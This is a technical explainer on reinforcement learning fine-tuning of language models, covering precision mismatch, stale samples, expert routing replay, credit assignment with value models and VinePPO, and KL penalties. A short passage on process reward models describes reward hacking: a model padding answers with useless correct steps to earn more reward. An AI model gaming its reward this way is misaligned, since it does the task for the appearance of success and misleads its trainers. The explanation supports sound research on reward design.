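In FP16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice and adding 0.006 once both give about 1.0059. But FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, so very small gradients round to zero. Training code avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large number before backpropagation and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Developers prefer BF16 for pretraining because it makes this scaling unnecessary, but Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs less range, since pretraining has already settled the typical size of the model's numbers.

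In comparisons of training rewards, FP16 gave more stable training and faster convergence across several algorithms, including GRPO, GSPO and a plain policy gradient. The models tested included a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. The improvement probably doesn't come from better answers at the start, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on AIME 2024 in each precision before training: 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit. The claim that FP16 "virtually eliminates" the mismatch is too strong for the paper's offline comparison, which shows a clear reduction. FP16 also doesn't help developers who generate answers in 8-bit precision to save time.

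Another approach, which VeXact uses, is to run batch-invariant kernels. These low-level routines add numbers in the same order regardless of how many answers the engine processes at once. They are slower than ordinary kernels, and they remove the mismatch only if the training engine uses matching routines.

### Samples that age

The engine factor stays roughly constant during training, but the staleness factor grows because each update moves the model further from the policy that generated the samples. Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which old samples bias an update, the biased update moves the model further away, and the samples then match the model even less.

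They separated the two causes by training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from earlier. One inference engine had current weights but used 8-bit precision. Another used normal precision but kept the starting weights for all 40 steps. The table gives final test accuracy as a percentage. The starting model scored 8.2%, and ordinary on-policy training reached 46.5%.

| Correction | Low precision | Old weights |
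|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering fully repaired the low-precision run but did poorly with old weights, so a correction that works for one cause can fail for the other. The combination worked best with old weights but still fell far short of on-policy training. The test used only 64 problems with eight answers each, so the small differences in the low-precision column mean little.

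A low effective sample size, the measure introduced in the discussion of whole-answer ratios, is the warning sign for ageing samples. The *training inference mismatch* page in the documentation for Swift, a training library, lists it among the measures to log. Expressed as a share of the batch, it is 1 for four equal weights. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 have the same mean but give 0.29, because one sample has nearly all the weight.

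On Qwen3-1.7B, importance sampling kept the model close to the on-policy result until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Li and colleagues' own method copies the current weights to the inference engine whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold, and this prevented later collapses. One half may not be the right threshold in other settings, since the tests covered two small models, one puzzle and 40 steps.

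Training on old samples can also destabilise larger models. When Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers sampled two rounds earlier, rewards oscillated severely under both GRPO and GSPO.

### Experts that change

A mixture-of-experts model can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. In each layer, the router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores. Suppose it activates two of three experts, and the inference engine computes scores of 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000. If rounding in the training engine swaps the last two scores, the third expert replaces the second, which can change the layer's output substantially.

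Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the training and inference engines choose different experts for the same token in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then passed them through Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. Updates to the model also change its routing, so older samples cause the same problem.

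Routing Replay fixes the choice of experts during training. It comes in two forms:

- **Vanilla Routing Replay (R2)** reuses the experts that the training engine chose at the old weights. This removes routing changes caused by updates but leaves the difference between the engines.
- **Rollout Routing Replay (R3)** records the experts that the inference engine chose while it was writing the answer and reuses them in training. This deals with both causes.

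R3 fixes only which experts are active. In the example, the training engine must use the first two experts, but it computes their weights, 0.73 and 0.27, from its own scores of 2.000 and 1.000, so gradients can still reach the router. R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to the level of the dense model, and slowed training by 3.45%. Ma and colleagues also report that it prevented collapses and beat both GSPO and truncated importance sampling.

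Both forms of routing replay can make training optimise a slightly different model from the one that will generate the next answers, because the current model might have chosen different experts from the ones being replayed. R2 avoids this on the first update after sampling, when the old and current weights are the same, but R3 does not.

### Entropy

For a distribution with probabilities p, the entropy is

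H = −Σ p × ln p.

Training code usually averages entropy over the next-token distributions in a batch. For simplicity, the running example uses the entropy over whole answers. The starting policy, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), has an entropy of 0.80. If updates on other prompts moved it to (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the entropy would be 0.06. B and C would still be possible, but the model would almost never sample them. About 92% of groups of eight answers would contain only A, the wrong answer, and GRPO would learn nothing from them.

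Policy gradients tend to lower entropy when they reinforce tokens from successful answers that already have high probability. DAPO counteracts this by raising the upper clipping limit. LGPO also kept entropy higher than GRPO did on both Countdown and mathematics.

High entropy can also be a warning sign. In Lei and colleagues' tests, CISPO's entropy rose to extreme values as its reward collapsed, even with fresh samples. When Zhang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, GRPO ended with an entropy of 2.21, compared with 0.80 for LGPO, which earned the higher reward. A sudden rise or fall in entropy therefore shows that something is wrong, but does not identify the cause.

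### The Qwen experiments of December 2025

Zheng and colleagues at Qwen report the most extensive public test of these remedies in the same December 2025 paper where they defend token ratios as a first-order approximation. Their experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. In most of them, they took a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They deliberately made the mismatch between the inference and training engines large by running inference in 8-bit precision and training in BF16.

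The basic algorithm, MiniRL, modifies REINFORCE by subtracting the group's mean reward, weighting each token by its full importance ratio up to a cap of 5, and applying PPO's clipping rule to the staleness factor alone, with a range of 0.8 to 1.27. Each update used 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, for a total of 1,024 answers of up to 32,768 tokens. To vary the age of the samples, the team generated enough answers at a time for one, two, four or eight updates. They measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each.

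With one update per batch, clipping has no effect and the weight corrects only for the difference between the engines. MiniRL was stable and gave the best results in this setting. Without the weight, training collapsed quickly and entropy fell sharply, even though the samples came from the current model. Adding R3 reduced the KL divergence between the engines, but it did not improve accuracy or prevent the collapse when the weight was removed.

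With more updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay.

| Updates per batch | Best setting | What went wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | engine correction alone | rapid collapse without the correction |
| 2 | clipping and R2 | early collapse without clipping or without replay |
| 4 | clipping and R3 | early collapse without clipping or without replay; R2 also became unstable |
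| 8 | clipping and R3 | R2 became unstable |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3 does more harm than good when samples are fresh, because it changes the model being optimised, but that its benefits outweigh this harm as the samples get older. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but they did not test it separately.

R3 did not help in on-policy training, which conflicts with the findings of Ma and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues point out that the earlier runs lasted at most 180 steps and used BF16 for inference, which causes less mismatch. Either difference could explain the conflict.

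All the stable runs reached similar peak accuracy, whether they made one update per batch or several. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned three versions of a smaller mixture-of-experts model, each on answers from a different stronger model (Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b). After long reinforcement learning, the three versions also performed about equally well. In these tests, the stabilising methods mattered mainly because they let training continue long enough to reach that level. The tests covered only mathematics and mixture-of-experts models, and Routing Replay does not apply to dense models.

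### Is on-policy training stable?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of on-policy GRPO in their LGPO experiments to the lack of a working trust region. Zheng and colleagues' on-policy runs also lacked one, but they were stable.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts | dense models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters |
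| Main task | mathematics | Countdown |
| Answers per update in the main on-policy runs | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Engine correction | yes | none described |
| Advantage | reward minus group mean | also divided by standard deviation |
| Result | stable | late collapse |

The missing engine correction is the most likely explanation. Zheng and colleagues' runs collapsed without it. REINFORCE with VeXact stayed stable on-policy with neither clipping nor a correction, which shows that a trust region is not always necessary when the engines agree. However, LGPO also stayed stable without an engine correction in Zhang and colleagues' setup, so mismatch does not always cause collapse.

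Advantage scaling could also contribute to collapse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Dr. GRPO, which makes smaller updates, stayed stable without clipping, but those runs were short and not on-policy. The VeXact runs with REINFORCE also standardised their advantages and did not collapse, although they standardised over the whole batch instead of each group.

The collapse came late, so run length may explain why Chaudhry's GRPO runs, which stopped after 300 steps, showed no collapse. It would explain the Qwen result only if those runs also ended too early. None of these explanations is established. A direct test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' on-policy runs for at least 800 steps, with and without matching engines and with and without the division by the standard deviation.

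### What developers have published

Developers of large models combine these methods differently. The table lists choices that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen have made public. The Qwen rows describe research experiments and may not match how any released model was trained.

| Work | Published choice |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | GRPO with 16 answers per question |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | CISPO, with the model's output layer in 32-bit precision |
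| Qwen, July 2025 | GSPO, which clips whole answers |
| Qwen, December 2025 | token weights capped at 5, clipping and, off-policy, Routing Replay |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | faster batch-invariant kernels |
| MiniMax-M2 series (2026) | CISPO with only an upper cap on token weights |

These choices do not show which method is best, because the models, data and computing budgets differ. The methods also address different causes of collapse. For example, batch-invariant kernels act on the engine mismatch, while clipping mainly limits the effect of ageing samples. A partial fix may not be enough. Qi and colleagues report that, in earlier work, a 32-bit output layer alone did not prevent collapse.

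## Which tokens earned the reward?

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, even when the answer has thousands of them. Working out how much each token contributed to the reward is the credit assignment problem, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as an active area of research for reasoning models. Assigning credit more finely can make updates less noisy, but it takes extra computation or data, and some methods also change the goal of training.

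### The right gradient, with a lot of noise

Giving every token the final reward still produces the right gradient on average, as long as the answers are on-policy. Take all the answers that are identical up to and including token t. Their average reward is the expected reward after the model has chosen that token, which we can write as Q(yₜ). The later tokens only scatter individual rewards around this average, so over many samples

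average of r(y) × ∇ log π(yₜ) = average of Q(yₜ) × ∇ log π(yₜ).

In the running example, B and C each have an advantage of 0.7 if the baseline is 0.3. Once the model has picked their shared first token, the choice between their second tokens doesn't affect the reward, so the gradient there should be zero. But a sample of B pushes the logit of B's second token up by 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.23, and a sample of C pushes it down by 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.47. Because B appears twice as often as C, the pushes cancel on average. A small batch rarely contains exactly two Bs for every C, so sampling noise usually moves the logit.

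Long answers contain many tokens that have little effect on the reward. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) analysed solutions to MATH problems and found that most reasoning steps barely changed the model's chance of success. The noise from these tokens adds up and can swamp the signal from the few that mattered.

### How a value model splits the credit

A value model predicts the expected reward at each point in an unfinished answer. With rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the chance of success. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model or the reward model and give it an output layer that produces one number per token. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the final reward. This loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average reward of the answers that continue from that point.

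The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Suppose a correct answer has three steps, and the value is the chance of success. It starts at 0.3 and is 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 after the three steps, so the advantages are 0, 0.6 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, which is also the advantage of the whole answer, because the values in the middle cancel.

If the third step contains a mistake that makes the answer wrong, the advantages become 0, 0.6 and −0.9, for a total of −0.3. A method that uses only the final score would discourage all three steps equally, including the second, which raised the chance of success from 30% to 90%.

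If the values are exact, scoring each token by the change in value leaves the average gradient unchanged and reduces its noise. The value before the token is a baseline that depends only on earlier tokens, and the value after it replaces the final reward with its average. A learned value model makes mistakes, so it can change the average gradient.

### Generalised advantage estimation

If the value model is wrong, the step advantages are wrong, and more samples do not fix them. A safer estimate subtracts the value before the step from the actual final reward. This estimate is unbiased however poor the value model is, but it keeps the noise from the later tokens.

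Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a blend of the two. Let δₜ be the change in value at step t, with the actual reward taking the place of the last value. Without discounting, generalised advantage estimation (GAE) gives

advantage of step t = δₜ + λ × δₜ₊₁ + λ² × δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. For the correct three-step answer, the results are as follows.

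| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With λ = 0, each step's credit is only its own change in value. With λ = 1, its credit is the final reward minus the value before that step, so the first step also gets credit for the second step's success. In other answers, the first step loses credit because later steps fail. If the values are exact, these effects cancel on average.

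A low λ reduces noise but relies more heavily on the value model. When λ is below 1, training still aims to maximise the original reward, but inaccurate values can bias the update away from that reward's gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias more serious than noise, because it can lead training to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however many samples it uses. Their tests used simulated robots, whose rewards accumulate over time instead of arriving all at the end.

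### Why value models fail on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using PPO with its usual settings. The model's answers quickly became much shorter, and its accuracy fell. The researchers attribute this failure to two faults in the value model.

One source of error is starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The predicted value therefore rises as an answer gets longer, even if the reasoning has not improved. GAE treats each rise as a positive advantage and adds later rises to the credit for earlier tokens, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit. To correct this, Yuan and colleagues froze the language model, sampled answers from it and trained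 the value model on the answers' final rewards before starting reinforcement learning.

The other fault is that λ also affects the value model's training target. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% in the target for a token 100 positions earlier, and practically none 1,000 positions earlier. The rest of the target is the value model's own predictions, so the model learns almost nothing about early tokens from the actual result. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 to train the value model and kept λ below 1 for the language model. They call the combined method Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO.

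The table gives accuracy on AIME problems, as a percentage, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without separate values of λ | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With twice the context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO reached 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, therefore reflects both the repair and a longer context. On GPQA, a set of science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 49.4%.

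These results show that a value model can help with long answers, but they are weaker evidence about reward decay. The score of 29.4% is identical to that of a run that used λ = 1 for both models, where no decay can occur. This appears to show that the language model benefits from less noisy advantages, not that decay was harming the value model. DAPO also reached a similar score without a value model, starting from a Qwen base model of the same size, although its training data were different.

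Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the value model's errors. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH with PPO, then estimated the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations and averaging their rewards. The value model's accuracy was low at first, but it eventually came within 0.05 of this estimate about 65% of the time. For most of the training, it picked the best of five sampled next steps little more often than chance. Its errors were also larger at later steps in a solution, perhaps because early steps look more like the training data.

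A standard check, the share of variance in rewards that a value model explains, had not revealed these flaws. The value models in these experiments explained 70% to 90%, which normally indicates good training. The check may have missed the flaws because a value model can score well on it by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, while credit assignment depends on small differences between steps in the same solution.

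### VinePPO estimates values by trying again

Kazemnejad and colleagues' alternative, VinePPO, uses no value model. At the end of each reasoning step, it uses the current language model to finish the answer several times and takes the average reward as the value. All the tokens in a step then share the step's advantage. The model does not train on the extra answers.

VinePPO samples nine continuations per step by default. If the true chance of success is 0.3, the average of nine outcomes is typically off by about 0.15, so the credit for a single step is still noisy. But the errors average to zero, so VinePPO's gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the original gradient. It therefore keeps the original optimum, apart from the usual effects of PPO's clipping.

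The experiments used DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, each first given supervised fine-tuning on MATH or GSM8K. VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only the advantage estimate, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that change. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO, RLOO and ReST-EM on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH, the harder dataset. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so fitting the training problems faster does not fully explain its lead.

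The extra sampling made each round up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer updates that it still matched PPO's best accuracy in less time.

| Model | Fewer updates to match PPO's best | Less time to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

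Raising the number of continuations per step from one to three and then nine improved accuracy on the smaller model and shortened the total training time. But solutions to MATH and GSM8K problems are short by current standards. With nine continuations per step, an answer of ten equal steps needs 90 continuations, or about 50 full answers' worth of tokens. Doubling the number of steps, with each step the same length, doubles the number of continuations and roughly doubles their average length, so the computation roughly quadruples. VinePPO could use longer steps to save computation, but it would then assign credit more coarsely.

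Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, also restarted the model partway through an answer, but used correct demonstrations. The model first completes only the end of a demonstration, so a failure must come from the few steps it wrote. Training then moves the starting point back towards the prompt. On eight reasoning tasks with Llama2-7B (2023), mixing all the starting points beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points. Moving through them in strict stages helped only slightly. A model that succeeds from every starting point, including the bare prompt, is still optimal, but a less capable one may get better at finishing from easier starting points while getting worse at answering from the prompt alone.

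### Rewarding correct steps or rewarding progress

A process reward model scores each step as the model writes it. In the usual form, described by Xi and colleagues, it gives a reward at each step boundary and none at the tokens between. It is trained on judgements of individual steps, which require skilled annotators and cost much more than checking final answers.

The effect of rewarding individual steps depends on what the score measures. Suppose the process reward model gives 1 for every correct step, and the verifier adds 1 for a correct result. A correct three-step solution earns 4, while an answer with ten true but useless statements and a wrong result earns 10. Training would then favour padding, which is a form of reward hacking.

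Rewarding progress avoids this by basing each step's reward on the change in the chance of success. A step that leaves this chance unchanged earns 0 even if it is correct, as with the first step in the three-step example, where the chance stayed at 0.3. If one step lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.3 and the next restores it, they earn −0.6 and 0.6, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake and correcting it.

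Potential-based shaping gives a general test for whether such extra rewards change the goal. Choose any function Φ of an unfinished answer, called a potential, and add Φ(after) − Φ(before) to the reward for each step. Schulman and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with showing that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Over a whole answer, with no discounting, the additions sum to

Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt).

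The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt. If Φ is zero for every finished answer, the total reward of each answer changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the answers stays the same even if Φ is inaccurate.

The condition on finished answers is easy to break. If Φ is a process reward model's score and is not set to zero at the end, that score becomes part of the goal. Suppose the training code adds this score with a weight of 2. A wrong answer with a final score of 0.9 then gains 1.8, while a correct one with a final score of 0.2 gains 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The wrong answer receives more reward, even though every reward along the way measured progress.

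Some rewards fail the test but are still highest for the best answers. Xi and colleagues gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 if it was a number. A correct answer still earned 1, so the optimum was the same, but a model that could not solve a problem could now earn some reward by guessing a number.

If the shaping potential Φ is the value model's prediction, the shaped rewards are the changes δₜ that GAE adds up, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per step. With λ = 1, the predictions for later steps cancel, and the value model acts only as a baseline. They don't cancel completely when λ is below 1, so errors in the value model get into the gradient.

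### Reward models that score partial answers

An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score at the last token, so its scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties to the usual loss on pairs of answers. One is the squared difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. Both penalties move the earlier score towards the later one, which the code treats as fixed. In the ideal solution, each score equals the expected final score given the text so far, which is what a value model is supposed to learn.

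Nikulkov tested the method, called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), by showing reward models only the first half of each of two answers and checking whether they preferred the better answer. With Qwen3-32B, TCRM raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. The gain varied widely between models and was only 5.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B. In one example, an answer listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the error, then partly recovered as the later numbers were correct.

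TCRM is much weaker than a specialised model at finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning. On the ProcessBench benchmark, a version of TCRM based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 scored by the best comparable model trained without step labels. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3. This gap reflects model size as well as step labels.

In PPO, one frozen TCRM model can provide both the final reward and the values. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, while scores from the reward model stayed similar. A version that added small trainable matrices to produce the values won 33.7% of comparisons judged by a language model and lost 34.3%. The method therefore saved memory and time but did not improve the answers. Nikulkov trained the reward models on answers of at most 1,024 tokens, so the results may not apply to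 long reasoning.

Using TCRM to estimate values keeps the final score as the training objective, with the usual bias if λ is below 1. Rewarding each token with the change in score would also keep this objective, because the changes add up to the final score, but it would not make that score a better measure of what people want.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) points out that a new token-level reward model may improve results by scoring whole answers more accurately, rather than by placing credit better. An experiment in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2024) helps separate these effects. Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model to rewrite rejected answers into preferred ones. It rewards the tokens before its rewrite first differs from the answer and penalises later tokens that it would not have generated. The researchers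 gave these rewards either token by token or as a total at the end. Both versions give an answer the same total reward, so they have the same optimum.

The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, in percent.

| Reward for PPO | Summaries, 2B | Summaries, 7B | Safety, 2B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 61 | 54 | 59 | 60 |
| New reward model, total at the end | 80 | 78 | 71 | 64 |
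| New reward model, token by token | 83 | 81 | 88 | 81 |

For dialogue summaries, nearly all the improvement came from the new reward model, and placing rewards on individual tokens added only 3 points. For safety, placing rewards this way added 17 points for both models. The models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, are old, and the reported spread around most of these averages is large.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

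In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a selection method that takes much less computation. It restricts updates to tokens where the model's next-token distribution had high entropy, on the idea that the answer could have gone another way at those points. Training already computes the next-token probabilities, so finding these tokens requires neither a value model nor extra samples.

High entropy shows that the model was uncertain about a token, but not that the choice affected the reward. In the running example, the choice of the first token has an entropy of 0.61, and the choice of the second, between B and C, has an entropy of 0.64. A rule that trained only on the more uncertain token in B would train on the second, which has no effect on the reward, and ignore the first, which determines it.

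Dropping tokens removes part of the gradient but leaves the reward unchanged. A baseline still cancels out, because the entropy depends only on the text before the token. If the model gives a wrong token 99% probability, though, the entropy at that point is below 0.1, and the rule may never correct that token directly. Training can then stop before reaching the original optimum. But ignoring near-certain tokens may also make training more stable, since Qi and colleagues traced collapse in one of their tests to large cuts in the probability of tokens that were likely under the model.

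### Using feedback to mark individual tokens

A failed test often comes with an error message that contains more information than a score of 0. Self-distillation turns such feedback into credit for each token. The teacher and the student are the same network with and without the feedback, as in the EM method of Li and colleagues. Reducing KL(student ‖ teacher) at every position gives a sampled token an advantage of

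ln( teacher's probability / student's probability ).

If the student gives a faulty token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher, given the error message, assigns it 0.1, the token's advantage is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. Tokens on which the two agree get an advantage of zero, so the feedback mainly changes the parts of the answer to which it is relevant.

This changes the goal, because the student now does best by matching the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) never trains the teacher to use the feedback well, whereas Li and colleagues' method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), does so in its E-step. The teacher's target in that step is the student's own distribution, reweighted exponentially by reward. If the teacher matched this target exactly, copying the teacher would raise the expected reward, but in practice the teacher only approximates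 it.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | GRPO | SDPO | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3-8B | 45.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| Science | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.3 |
| Science | Qwen3-8B | 73.1 | 74.4 | 77.2 |
| Science | OLMo3-7B | 65.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

The programming gain could come just from the information in error messages, which GRPO does not use. The science results are better evidence that finer credit assignment helps. In those experiments, the feedback was a correct answer the model had written to the same question, so VPD used no information from outside the group of sampled answers. Li and colleagues also tried three ways of combining SDPO's signal with the verifier's reward in a single update. All three scored lower on average than VPD, and training was often unstable.

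GRPO still did best on difficult mathematics and with base models. In these settings SDPO collapsed, and VPD only delayed the collapse. Li and colleagues suggest that base models cannot yet make good use of feedback, and that imprecise feedback does more harm in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution. Training the teacher also made VPD 30% to 55% slower than SDPO.

### Can value models scale?

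Zheng and colleagues at Qwen left value models out of their December 2025 analysis, writing that they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to develop a general, scalable way to obtain reliable ones. They gave no data for this, but other results support part of the claim. Kazemnejad and colleagues' value models could barely rank the next steps in a solution, even after an extensive search for good PPO settings. VC-PPO's value model worked, but accuracy depended on how long it was trained beforehand. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of prior value training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

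Preparation that helps in one setting can hurt in another. When Nikulkov froze the language model for 25 steps so that an ordinary value model could catch up, the result was clearly worse than training both from the start. His model's answers were much shorter than those in Yuan and colleagues' work, and his reward came from a reward model instead of a verifier. Results also conflict on whether a value model must keep learning. Nikulkov's frozen value model was good enough, but TEMPO, the method for questions without known answers, stopped improving when its value model stayed fixed.

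"Impossible" is too strong, however, since VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 to 10 points on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model. VinePPO's results also suggest that value models have done poorly partly because their values were inaccurate, not because finer credit assignment doesn't help. None of these experiments has shown a single recipe that works across tasks and model sizes without special preparation.

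Finer credit should matter most in long tasks with tools, where a single score may cover thousands of decisions. These tasks are also harder for the methods described here, and none of the experiments tested them. VinePPO depends on restarting from any point. With plain text, this only requires feeding the partial answer back in, but if the model has already edited files or sent a message, the training system must also restore the files and messages as they were at that point. A tool's result can also change the chance of success through luck. If a search happens to return the right page and the value rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the model deserves credit only for the average result of running that search, and a single run is not enough to determine that average.

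## What does a KL penalty to the starting model optimise?

Methods that penalise distance from a reference model, π_ref, maximise

J(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Some common implementations, including GRPO's, aim at a slightly different policy, because differentiating their estimate of the penalty gives the gradient of a different KL divergence.

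### A different goal, not a smaller step

A KL penalty to the starting model changes which policy is best, because it measures distance from a model that normally stays fixed. A trust region measures distance from the sampling policy, which changes with every batch. It restricts each update, but many small updates can still move the model far from where it started if that raises the reward.

To find the best policy, apply the exponential reweighting of the E-step to the reference model, with β as the temperature:

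π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that this is the optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

The table applies the formula to the running example, with the starting policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) as the reference model. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

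| β | A | B | C | J | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.507 | 0.253 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.639 | 0.320 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| near 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.20 |

With β = 0.5, moving from the second row to the last would raise J from 0.76 to 1 but lower the penalised objective from 0.54 to 0.40. The last row is the posterior of plain EM. B stays twice as likely as C in every row because they earn the same reward. Without a penalty, any split between B and C would be optimal, but even a tiny β determines the split.

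In practice β can be very small. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used 0.005 in some runs. At that value, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e²⁰⁰ before rescaling, so the optimum is practically the EM posterior. Even so, the penalty can discourage unnecessary changes in long answers. A change of style that adds 0.1 nats at each of 1,000 tokens adds 100 nats in total, a penalty equal to 0.5 of reward.

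### The optimum as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some favourable evidence given the answer, and π* is the posterior. This likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the interpretation requires that no reward be positive. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward meets this requirement without changing π*.

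In the running example, subtracting 1 from each reward gives −1 for A and 0 for B and C. With β = 0.5, the likelihood is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for A and 1 for B and C. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.095, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum of 0.395 gives the second row of the table. The update is like learning that an answer passed a test that accepts every correct answer and 13.5% of wrong ones. With a smaller β, the test accepts fewer wrong answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly contrasts treating evidence as absolute truth with the modest update that a strong penalty produces.

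Under this interpretation, we can sample from the optimum without any training by drawing answers from the reference model, keeping every correct one and keeping each wrong one with probability 0.135. The kept answers follow π* exactly, and each takes about 2.5 draws to obtain. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and fine-tuning as two ways of approximating the same posterior. They recommend choosing the target separately from the method used to approximate it, because a project can fail by picking a bad target or by approximating a good one badly.

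They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect. Earlier work had found that models lost fluency and variety in several tasks. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, had obtained comparable results. The argument is weaker for verifier rewards, which often give many different answers the same top score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the 2025 models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

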